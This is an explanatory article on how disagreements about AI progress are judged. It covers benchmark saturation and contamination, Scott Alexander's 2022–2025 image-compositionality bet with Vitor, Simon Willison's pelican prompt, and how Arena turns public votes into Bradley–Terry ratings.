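# How to judge whether AI progress has occurred: public comparisons, bets and panels of judges

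## Why disputes about AI progress need a judge

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means, roughly, that newer systems do more than older ones, or do the same things better. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark automatically against an answer key. Benchmarks settle many questions, but people who disagree about AI often disagree about abilities that no answer key covers, or about whether a higher score shows greater ability. They then rely on human judgement. They compare two systems' outputs and ask which is better, put the question to a panel, or bet money on a stated outcome.

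Some of these disagreements come only from differences in experience. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's description of two groups who talk past each other. One has tried a free chatbot or its voice mode and remembers the silly mistakes. The other uses the newest paid models for programming, mathematics and research, and has watched them restructure whole codebases. Showing the first group what the second uses might settle that disagreement, but probably not every one. In Experimental History's *Infinite midwit*, a professional writer grants that chatbots now have faultless grammar and can count the letters in "strawberry", but still finds the hole at the centre of their abilities as big as it was in 2022. His complaint is about the quality of their prose, which two people can judge differently after reading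 the same page.

### Better than before, good enough, as good as people

"AI has progressed" can stand for at least three claims, and each needs its own test.

The most modest claim of progress is that a new system is better than an old one. One can test this by giving both systems the same requests under the same conditions and counting how often the new one does better. Nobody has to set a pass mark or recruit people to do the task. However, the result shows only which system is better, not by how much, since a system that is slightly better every time wins every comparison, just as a vastly better one would.

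A second kind of claim is that a system has reached a fixed threshold. Someone has to set the pass mark before seeing the results, because the choice of mark can decide the verdict. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a graph of the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human programmer would need. When Anthropic's model Mythos reached about sixteen hours, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the graph, since it could do nearly everything METR had prepared. Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the graph is based on only a 50% success rate. He argued that if the required rate were 80% or 95%, models would still have plenty of room to improve on the same tasks. The two men had the same results but disagreed about how reliable a system must be before its success counts.

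Testing the third claim, that a system matches people, requires people to do the same tasks with comparable time and tools, and somebody has to decide which people. Researchers often skip this step. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) and found a comparison with a human baseline in 32.4% of them. Even when researchers include a baseline, it can be weak. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR measured how long people take on tasks using a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers.

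An AI system can be compared with its earlier version, a fixed threshold or human performance, and the results can differ. Suppose a housing charity uses an AI writing assistant to draft letters to landlords. The old version produces 45 usable letters out of 100, and the new one produces 62. The new version is better than the old but falls short of a threshold of 80. It does better than trainees, who produce 55, but worse than experienced caseworkers, who produce 90. Someone who says "it has made real progress" and someone who says "it still isn't good enough" can both be right about these letters, but they may argue for a long time before they realize it.

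### What an answer key leaves undecided

If benchmarks could test all three claims for every ability, nobody would need judges. They fall short in several ways, and one is that they wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest level anyone has reached, that the scores no longer separate them reliably. They measure this with an index. Take the gap between the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$, and divide it by the standard error of that gap, the amount by which it would typically wobble by chance:

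$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

An $S$ near 1 means the leading models are indistinguishable. The effective number of questions, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the square root of the actual number, which is meant to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. On a test of 900 questions where the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best scores 90%, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 30, the standard error is about 7 points, and $S$ is 0.72. Akhtar and colleagues count an $S$ of 0.7 or above as high saturation, and 29 of their 60 benchmarks reached that level.

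That figure is less certain than it sounds because it depends on how the questions are weighted. Counting all 900 questions at full weight shrinks the standard error to 1.3 points, which makes the same 4-point gap more than three standard errors wide and lowers $S$ almost to zero. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole set, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the ranking from least to most saturated hardly changed. We can therefore be fairly confident about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but less confident that half of them are saturated. Saturation is not always a bad sign either. If the test was a good one, scores bunched near the top may mean that the leading models have mastered the task, but the scores alone don't show whether they have.

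A test can also run out of hard questions before anyone knows how good a model is. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated in early 2026 could complete 12-hour tasks. The model had solved some of the hardest problems in the set, so few were left that could establish its upper limit, and METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

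Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains a test's questions or answers, or close copies of them. This can happen without cheating. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), it usually happens when developers collect text from the web that includes the benchmark's own files, blog posts or teaching materials that discuss its questions, or practice sets that resemble it. Some developers also add test items on purpose. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a simple sign of contamination. One question in a school mathematics benchmark contains the words "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If someone types only "Jerica is" and the model completes the sentence exactly, the question was very likely in its training data.

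The newest evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which describes a test of four public base models, models that have not yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test, along with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, together with the reference solutions. It also had the highest average of the four across 20 benchmarks, 85.17. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, its average fell to 68.55, the lowest, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The penalty is harsh because ERNIE gets no credit even for leaked problems it could have solved unaided, so 68.55 is not a fair estimate of its ability either. But the test does show that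 ERNIE's original first place is very weak evidence that it was the most capable of the four.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports a milder result for finished models that bears on the three claims. The researchers ran two of these models on 89 coding tasks and then on altered versions of the same tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of that fall may come from the altered tasks being harder. Kimi leads on both versions, so the results still support a claim that it is better than DeepSeek at this kind of work, but not a claim that it solves four tasks in five.

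Fresh questions and longer tests would fix much of this, but benchmarks would still mostly cover work that comes with an answer key. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, where an answer counts only if it agrees with the stored one. Human ratings played some part in 13.0%, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers coded a sample of 46 articles and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers articles only up to 2024. But the gap between exact matching and human ratings is too large for either problem to explain. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls the result a selection bias, because mechanical marking favours well-defined tasks over messy real work. Lee points out that people may not even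 agree afterwards on whether somebody did real work well.

The bias would matter less if AI improved at the same rate on all tasks, but there is good reason to doubt that it does. Developers train current models partly by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass an automatic check. This training works best on tasks with an answer key, which are also the tasks that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* documents a clear speed-up since the first "reasoning" models of 2024, but cautions that its data lean on programming and mathematics and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

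In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They are writing about AI systems that do AI research, where most evaluations use tasks with easily checked results. Their evidence comes from an experiment described in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The experimenters gave AI agents (models that work through many steps on their own) the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. They then asked the original human authors to review the agents' papers, and the authors rejected both outright.

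Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that a machine had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem, as AI as Normal Technology concedes. A single round of rejections can show a gap, but showing that the gap is "growing" takes repeated rounds, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to run such tests regularly. Still, the existence of some gap fits with how developers train models. An open-ended task has no stored answer to match, so the only available measure is the opinion of somebody who has looked at the work. If the gap does widen, benchmark scores will become a poorer guide to the tasks they can't cover, and more of the argument will depend on such opinions. Human judges won't find this easy, because harder tasks are often harder to evaluate too, as The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* notes. Its example of perhaps the worst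 case is a business plan that is persuasive but full of flaws.

### Comparison, panel and bet

In a side-by-side comparison, a judge receives one request and two or more outputs for it, and says which is best. The organizer repeats this over many requests, often with many judges, and reports a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges preferred one side. Public voting sites use the same procedure but let any visitor judge. The method is well suited to testing whether a new system is better than an old one. It can also test whether a system matches people, if one of the outputs is a person's work.

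A panel is a group of people, lay or expert, who each give an opinion. A rule agreed beforehand, such as a majority, an average or unanimity, combines the opinions into one verdict. Panel members may look at outputs, or they may use what they already know to answer a broad question such as how fast AI has advanced. The spread of opinions is worth recording, because a five-to-four verdict shows less agreement than a nine-to-nothing one. One reason to use several people is that a single judge may be inconsistent. Schipper (2026), in *Eight reports, one bar*, describes judging eight entries in a three-day AI safety contest. He wrote down his criteria before he started, but when he checked his marks with a script, he found that his standard had still slipped by three quarters of a level.

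When two people dispute a claim about the future, they can bet on it by replacing the claim with a specific test, setting a deadline and putting up stakes. Both sides must therefore say in advance what would prove them wrong. At the deadline, somebody checks the test, and the loser pays. This still requires judgement, and quite often a comparison or a panel decides the bet, as in a 2022 bet about image generators.

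Marta, who works at a housing charity, thinks the new version of the writing assistant drafts better letters than the old one. Her colleague Joris thinks the letters are merely longer. They pick twenty tenants' problems, have each version write a letter for each problem, and ask three caseworkers to choose the better letter in every pair. Before the caseworkers read the letters, another colleague removes the version names and shuffles the order. This is blind judging, in which judges aren't told who or what made each output, and it keeps the caseworkers from voting for whichever version they already favour. It works imperfectly here because a caseworker who has heard that the new version is wordy can guess which letter is which.

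They bet a dinner on it, so they need resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide who wins. "The new version writes better letters" is too vague. They agree that Marta wins if, by the end of June, most of the three caseworkers prefer the new version's letter in at least 15 of the 20 cases, with no ties allowed. The high threshold makes a win by luck less likely. If the two versions were equally good and each case were a coin toss, the new one would still win 13 or more cases about 13% of the time, but 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

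In June one of the letters breaks off in the middle of a sentence. Marta wants to run the request again, and Joris wants to count it as a loss. The criteria don't cover this, so they take it to the adjudicator, the person they chose at the start to settle disagreements. Joris also objects that Marta took the twenty problems from the charity's own website, which prints a sample letter beside each one. The developer may have collected those pages when training the new version. If so, the test is contaminated, and the caseworkers might be admiring letters that another caseworker wrote years ago. Marta could then win the dinner under the criteria as written without showing that the new version writes better letters. To find that out, they would need twenty problems that nobody has published.

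## Giving new models the same prompts: the image bet of 2022 to 2025

Marta and Joris need unpublished problems, but many public comparisons reuse a single published one. Someone gives each new model the same prompt, the written request that a model answers, and posts the results. Since October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison has asked language models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code, shape by shape, so a model that produces only text can attempt one. By late 2026 Willison had 163 posts in the series.

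The other famous prompt came from a critic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In 2022 Google announced Imagen, which turns a description into a picture, and advertised its deep understanding of language. Marcus replied in *Horse rides astronaut* that Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse very well, but failed all four times to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Lovering's *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* reports a similar pattern in another image model, Stable Diffusion. The more often a combination of subject, verb and object appeared in the training data, the better the model drew it, and the worse it drew the reverse. The horse prompt therefore helps to distinguish a model that follows the sentence from one that draws the more common picture.

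Marcus tried it again in June 2025 on Google's Imagen 4, and *Image generation* reports no successes in four attempts. In April 2026 somebody combined the two famous prompts and asked OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison (2026) posted the picture, which has all four stacked in the right order. The model also added an unrequested road sign reading "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

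Anyone can look at the 2022 horse and the 2026 horse and see which is better, without trusting somebody else's scoring. The comparison is decent evidence that new models do this task better than old ones, but weak evidence about anything broader, partly because one drawing is a small part of what a model does. A model running on Willison's laptop drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7 did, and few people would conclude that the laptop model was more capable. Whoever picks the prompt also has a lot of influence over the result, since an enthusiast can pick one that works and a sceptic can pick one that fails.

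Readers often don't know how many attempts a picture took. In *It's like déjà vu all over again*, Marcus describes getting Google's Gemini to draw the horse only after several failed rounds, and then in one picture out of three. He reported the failures, but if he had posted only the successful picture, the task would have looked easy for the model. The judging is also rarely blind, since the audience usually knows which picture came from the new model. Willison calls his own test "deeply unscientific".

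Contamination is another problem, and it gets more likely as a prompt gets more famous. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, argued that a lab that trained for his prompt would get caught when he tried other animals on other vehicles and got worse drawings. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran that check systematically. He combined eight animals with six vehicles, had seven models draw each combination three times, and had another model grade all 1,008 drawings. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd out of 48. Since that combination may be hard to draw, Castillo also checked whether any lab did better on it than its other drawings and the other labs' results would predict. None did by a statistically significant margin.

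This makes crude cheating unlikely but doesn't rule out subtler kinds. The margins of error were about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, so a small boost would have gone unnoticed. Castillo measured each lab against the average lab, so his comparison wouldn't show the effect of training that all the labs had done equally. He himself points out that a lab that trained its model on SVG drawings in general would look exactly like a lab with a better model.

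### The terms

The image bet between Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and a commenter called Vitor used the same basic method, but with rules. In 2022 Alexander was trying to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's new image model, which tended to include everything he asked for but combine it wrongly. He predicted that slightly better models would fix most of this within months. Vitor thought this was naive. He believed the mistakes showed that such systems had no internal model of the world, and he called the problem "AI-complete", meaning roughly that only a machine with general intelligence could solve it. They were arguing about compositionality, the ability to combine parts as described, such as putting lipstick on the fox rather than the astronaut when the prompt asks for that.

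Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms of June 2022. On June 1, 2025 they would take the best image model that either of them could get access to, with Alexander choosing which, and ask it for:

- stained glass showing a woman in a library, and on her shoulder a raven that holds a key in its beak
- an oil painting in which a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
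- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space, holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral, holding a red basketball

The model would make ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular". If he and Vitor disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge. The loser would pay $100. The data-labelling company Surge AI, which later checked the results, put the stake at $3,000 without explaining the figure. The $100 figure is more credible because it appears in the original terms and matches what Alexander asked Vitor for at the end.

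### A victory that lasted a few days

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won, almost three years early. Readers with access to unreleased models had run his prompts. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gives DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion zero out of five each, Google's Parti two and Imagen three. For Imagen, he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball. Parti also got a third prompt right, but only in the eleventh image, so it didn't count.

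Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced all the humans with robots. He thought this made the farmer prompt harder, because the figure had to look like both a robot and a farmer. He therefore marked it leniently. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten suspected that the swap made other prompts easier. A model trained on thousands of pictures of men in top hats is likely to put the hat on the man, but robots rarely wear one, so the model may put it on the cat without parsing the sentence correctly. Both effects are plausible, but nobody measured either.

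Readers objected so strongly that Edwin Chen of Surge AI offered to have his company's professional raters judge the pictures. Ten raters compared each picture with its prompt. For the cat, nine accepted one picture and seven accepted two others. They split five to five on the best llama picture, partly because some saw the supposed bell as a globe and some thought the robot was holding it. They rejected the raven, the fox and the farmer. The bet's terms did not say how to count a split panel, but this did not affect the result, because Alexander would have had only two prompts even with the llama.

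Surge AI also showed raters the pictures without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts were. In the published sample, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, and nobody put the bell on the llama's tail (one rater put it on the neck, another on the snout). Raters mistook the raven's key for a cane, an umbrella or a donut. Hiding the prompts helps keep raters from seeing what they expect to see, but the test is too strict to use alone, because nobody guessed that the cat picture was set in a factory either, and most raters agreed that the picture matched its prompt once they could read it.

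In a separate blind comparison, 20 raters judged whether Imagen's or DALL-E 2's pictures matched the same prompts more accurately. They preferred Imagen on the raven, the llama and (slightly) the cat, and DALL-E 2 on the fox and (slightly) the farmer. This three-to-two result is no evidence of a difference, because if the models were equally good, Imagen would still win at least three of five prompts half the time. Alexander had written that Imagen was better than DALL-E 2 at putting the lipstick on the fox, but the blind raters whose comments Surge published found lipstick on some of DALL-E 2's foxes and none on Imagen's. Surge allowed that Alexander may have had sharper copies of the pictures, but he also knew which model was new and had a bet that depended on the result.

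Alexander withdrew his claim. Vitor, who had taken the other side of the bet, had a separate complaint that Alexander had adjusted the terms, declared victory and taken it back without asking him. Three years later, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander accepted the complaint and apologized.

### From two out of five to five out of five

Alexander's annual forecasting contest included the question of whether an AI would win the bet by the end of 2023, and Surge tested again in January 2024. Five raters looked at ten images per prompt from each of two models. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine of ten images and the farmer in two of ten, but it never got the raven, the llama or the fox right, so it scored two out of five.

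DALL-E 3 would have won if Surge AI had accepted either of two pictures of the fox. In one, the fox wore red lipstick but floated in front of the astronaut, who wasn't holding it. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, and a generous judge might have seen lipstick on it, but people who described the picture without knowing the prompt saw its tongue or a cherry at its mouth.

Many forecasters had expected a model to win. Traders on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, had put the chance at 62%. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had a community prediction of 90% from 85 forecasters. The question resolved No, and some traders were furious. One called Chen an asshole. Forecasters had been predicting Chen's strictness as much as the models' ability, since the Metaculus question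 asked whether a model would win "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction".

In December 2024 Alexander thought pictures from Google's Imagen 3 deserved three out of five, enough to win the bet. But he couldn't reach Chen, so he let the bet run to its deadline. On June 1, 2025 a reader gave the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to Alexander, it got all five right on the first try.

Gwern agreed that Scott Alexander had won, and was willing to call the basketball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten still thought the ball was orange. Another complained that the dark lines in the "stained glass" didn't join up as the metal strips in a real window must. Rejecting both pictures would still have left three, which was enough to win the bet. The outcome no longer depended on how generously somebody read one or two pictures, as it had in 2022 and 2024, and Vitor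 conceded.

### What ten tries do to the odds

Marcus had objected in 2022 to the ten attempts. No schoolchild gets ten tries at each exam question, Marcus (2022) wrote in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*. It is easy to work out how much the extra attempts help. Suppose that each image is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A prompt fails only if all ten images are wrong, so it passes with probability $q$, and Alexander wins if three, four or five prompts pass:

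$$q = 1-(1-p)^{10}, \qquad P(\text{win}) = 10q^3(1-q)^2 + 5q^4(1-q) + q^5$$

| Chance that one image is right | Chance that a prompt passes | Chance of winning the bet | Chance of winning with one image per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 5.8% |

Alexander would thus probably win with a model that gets nine images out of ten wrong. His odds are even when about one image in fifteen is right, although a person who asked that model for a single picture would nearly always get a wrong one. Vitor had in effect bet that the best model of 2025 would still get almost every image wrong. One reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that three good images among the 50, a success rate of 6%, could win Alexander the bet.

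However, a real model's successes cluster on certain prompts, unlike in the formula. In January 2024 DALL-E 3 got 11 of its 50 images right, or 22%. If that rate had applied equally to every prompt, it would have won more than 99 times out of 100. It lost because it needed successes on three prompts and had them on only two, nine for the cat and two for the farmer. When a model can't draw a bell on a llama's tail, most of its ten attempts repeat the mistake. Requiring three different prompts was a much better safeguard than the arithmetic suggests, and the ten tries mattered most for prompts that a model could sometimes get right.

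Trying several models is another way to get more attempts. If four models each had a 32% chance of winning, and their results were independent, at least one would win about 79% of the time. Marcus criticized Alexander for running five models and celebrating the best result, though Alexander ran only four because he forgot to test Midjourney. The terms let him choose the best model, and the bet was about what the best one could do. But if he chose it by its score on the bet's own prompts, some of that score would be luck. He could have removed that luck by picking the model first and then asking it for ten new images per prompt.

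GPT-4o's result mostly avoids this problem. It got all five images right on its first attempts. A model that gets only one image in ten right would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing that, so GPT-4o's success rate is almost certainly higher.

### Has AI mastered compositionality?

Alexander opened his 2025 post by recalling a bet that AI would "master image compositionality" by June 2025, but the word "master" isn't in the terms. In 2022 he had written that he did not want to claim that Imagen had fully mastered it, only that it had improved enough to win the bet. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, agreed that Alexander had won but thought the bet was stupid. The five prompts had been public for three years, and a developer can add training material for any known weakness. A model that then succeeds on those prompts may still have no general ability to combine parts.

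To show this, he asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with five figures in a row. Starting from the left, he wanted a person with only one arm, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child who carries a donkey, and a doctor who carries a bicycle that has no wheels. The model failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel.

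The contamination claim is the weaker of the two in Marcus's objection. Alexander replied that GPT-4o did about as well on other prompts of similar difficulty. One reader suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit in eyeshadow, and found the result convincing. Marcus himself reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. If it had only memorized the bet's five scenes, it should have failed on these new ones.

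Training on similar prompts is harder to rule out, and developers do it openly. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) describes tuning a model on 50,000 prompts built to resemble those in GenEval2, a test of how well image models combine objects, colours, counts and relations. The researchers removed any prompt that matched one in the test, so a model that does well has learned more than the answers, since it has to draw scenes it has never seen. But it has trained for one kind of scene, and its score doesn't show how far the skill extends to others.

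His other claim, that five successes don't establish a general ability, is right. Alexander picked the five prompts himself, but even if they had been a random sample of all such prompts, a model that could manage only 55% of them would pass all five about one time in twenty. Marcus's counterexamples are biased the other way, because he looked for prompts that fail, found several within an hour, and didn't count the ones that worked. His stage scene also has more parts than any of the bet's prompts, and several of those parts are bodies that would be rare in training images. The scene shows that GPT-4o had limits, but not whether the difficulty was combining parts, the number of parts, or drawing unusual bodies such as a dog with five legs.

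Alexander acknowledged that GPT-4o had limits. It couldn't quite produce an image he had asked for, of a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a particular headline, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. He guessed that the model was like a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but admitted he couldn't prove this.

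He argued mainly from the trend. In 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he noted that Marcus had published lists of things that OpenAI's language models got wrong, and that later models got most of them right. He expected image models to improve in the same way, and they did. Marcus had already granted that newer models were probably more likely to get any given example right, but he denied that this affected the underlying problem. So the two mostly agree about the pictures, but disagree about whether a system that keeps failing on harder prompts is slowly acquiring the ability or lacks it altogether. No fixed set of prompts can settle that, because a sceptic can respond to every success by asking for something harder.

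The result was much worse for Vitor's claim that solving the problem would take something close to general intelligence, because GPT-4o drew all five scenes without it. Making models bigger may not have been enough, though. A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that the jump came from a new design in which one model handles both words and images. In earlier systems, a language model wrote prompts for a separate image generator. The bet's terms covered only the pictures, so its result doesn't show which explanation is right.

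### Harder prompts in 2026

Marcus predicted in 2025 that clear failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. A year before that deadline they still are, though the prompts have to be more demanding. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tested about twenty systems on 801 prompts chosen for difficulty, such as a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. Its strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every requirement. One category covers requests that contradict common sense, such as a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score, and is probably the closest to the bet's prompt about a fox in lipstick.

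| System | Strict score, all prompts | Strict score, requests against common sense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 14.0 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 27.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.5 | 38.4 |

The first four rows are successive OpenAI image models and show the trend that Alexander relied on. The scores also suggest that Marcus wouldn't have to search long for failures. Hu and colleagues looked for prompts at the edge of what models can do, so the scores are not success rates for ordinary requests. A language model marked the pictures, and they dropped those it couldn't mark reliably. On the older and easier GenEval test, scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. That figure may overstate the models' ability.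 *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) argues that simple prompts dominate such averages and hide large differences on demanding ones.

The last two rows show that GPT-Image-2.5's score more than doubled when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. Rewording also helped in 2022, when a Google scientist used it to get Imagen to put the horse on top of the astronaut. Since Imagen could draw the scene, Marcus concluded that the weak point was the link between language and image. That explanation fits some of the new results too, but much of the gain came on prompts with a hidden calculation, where the language model can presumably work out the answer first and put it in the new prompt. On spatial and 3D prompts, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 with rewriting.

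GPT-6 Astra did best by writing a program that draws the picture, much as models do for Willison's pelican, although the results were less attractive. Alexander had guessed in 2025 that models would handle harder prompts once they could draw one part at a time and check it against the request. *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a similar procedure. The researchers wanted one correct picture for each of GenEval2's 800 prompts, which specify between three and ten objects, attributes and relations. They generated candidates with GPT-Image-1 and Nano Banana, had a model check each one, edited the faulty pictures and checked them again. For every prompt, they got a picture that passed both the model's check and their own inspection, though they warn that a few mistakes may remain.

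## How public votes become a ranking

Arena is a public website for comparing AI models where visitors supply the prompts and act as judges, whereas the image bet fixed its prompts and its judge in advance. It began in 2023 as an academic project called Chatbot Arena, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company. On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its main text leaderboard, using 9,241,799 votes. Journalists and AI companies quote the ranking, and some prediction markets pay out according to which company leads it.

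Suppose Marta wants to see how other models would handle one of her tenants' problems. She describes it on Arena and asks for a letter to the landlord. Arena sends the request to two models and shows her both letters without naming the models. She votes for one letter or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. Visitors can also pick two models by name and compare them, but Arena's *FAQ* says those votes don't count towards the ranking.

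This is blind judging on a very large scale, but it has weaknesses. An answer can reveal which model wrote it, although Arena has a filter for such votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Marta knows what she wanted from the letter, but nobody checks that she has read both versions to the end. Her vote also counts as much as one from a visitor who is testing the models on riddles.

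### From votes to scores

Ranking models by their plain win rates would be unfair, because a model that mostly meets weak opponents wins more often than one that meets strong ones. Arena instead fits the votes to a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams. Each model $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$, and the chance that a voter prefers its answer to model $j$'s depends only on the difference between their strengths:

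$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

A computer then finds the set of strengths that makes the actual votes most probable. It can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as votes involving other models connect them. This works only if voters' preferences fit a single order. If voters preferred A to B for its jokes, B to C for its accuracy, and C to A for its brevity, no set of strengths could describe all three results.

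The basic formula covers only wins and losses, so Arena counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, as Huang, Shen and colleagues describe in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). If a model wins 50 votes out of 100, loses 30 and ties 20, it gets 120 wins out of 200, or 60%. Leaving out the ties would give it 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. This choice matters because ties make up about a quarter of the votes on the leading models. The version of Arena's table that leaves out ties has wider gaps between strong and weak models.

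Arena then converts the strengths into scores that look like chess ratings. On the usual scale, the score is $R_i = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\theta_i + c$, where the constant $c$ is the same for every model. (Huang and colleagues write the multiplier as 400, which gives the same scores if the strengths are measured in powers of ten.) The formula becomes

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

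A model rated 100 points above another should get about 64% of the votes, counting each tie as half a vote, because $10^{-0.25}$ is 0.562 and 1 divided by 1.562 is 0.64. For a gap of 10 points, $10^{-0.025}$ is 0.944, and the higher-rated model's expected share is only about 51%.

| Gap in points | Expected share of votes for the higher model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.1% |
| 7 | 51.0% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
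| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

On November 22, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the table with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. If the scores were exactly right, voters would prefer Carbon to Argon 51 times in 100, a difference hardly anyone would notice in daily use.

The scores are approximate. A model with $n$ votes against evenly matched opponents has a 95% margin of error of roughly $680/\sqrt{n}$ points, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allow it to list a model after 1,000 votes, when the margin is about 21 points, though it usually waits for more. In another table from late 2026, Arena gives the top model 1,526 points, plus or minus 10, and the next one 1,522, plus or minus 5. Those scores are too close to show which model is better.

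Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" next to each rank to make this visible. To find a model's best possible rank, it assumes that the model's true score is at the top of its margin and that every other model's is at the bottom. For the worst rank, it assumes the reverse. Both leaders in the late-2026 table have a spread of 1 to 3. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in 24th place, but its spread runs from 9th to 50th. The spread is a much better guide than the single rank, though it is cautious, since hundreds of true scores are unlikely to all be at the ends of their margins at once.

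Rankings in smaller categories can be far less certain. In its French-language table of December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranked a Baidu model first based on 179 votes, with a rank spread from 1st to 38th.

### Reading progress from a relative score

Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding 500 points to every model's score would leave all the predictions unchanged. Arena therefore has to choose a reference point, and in the version that Huang and colleagues describe, it fixed the score of an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. A score of 1,527 shows how a model does against the others on the list, with the prompts and voters that Arena happened to get, and is not an absolute measure of ability.

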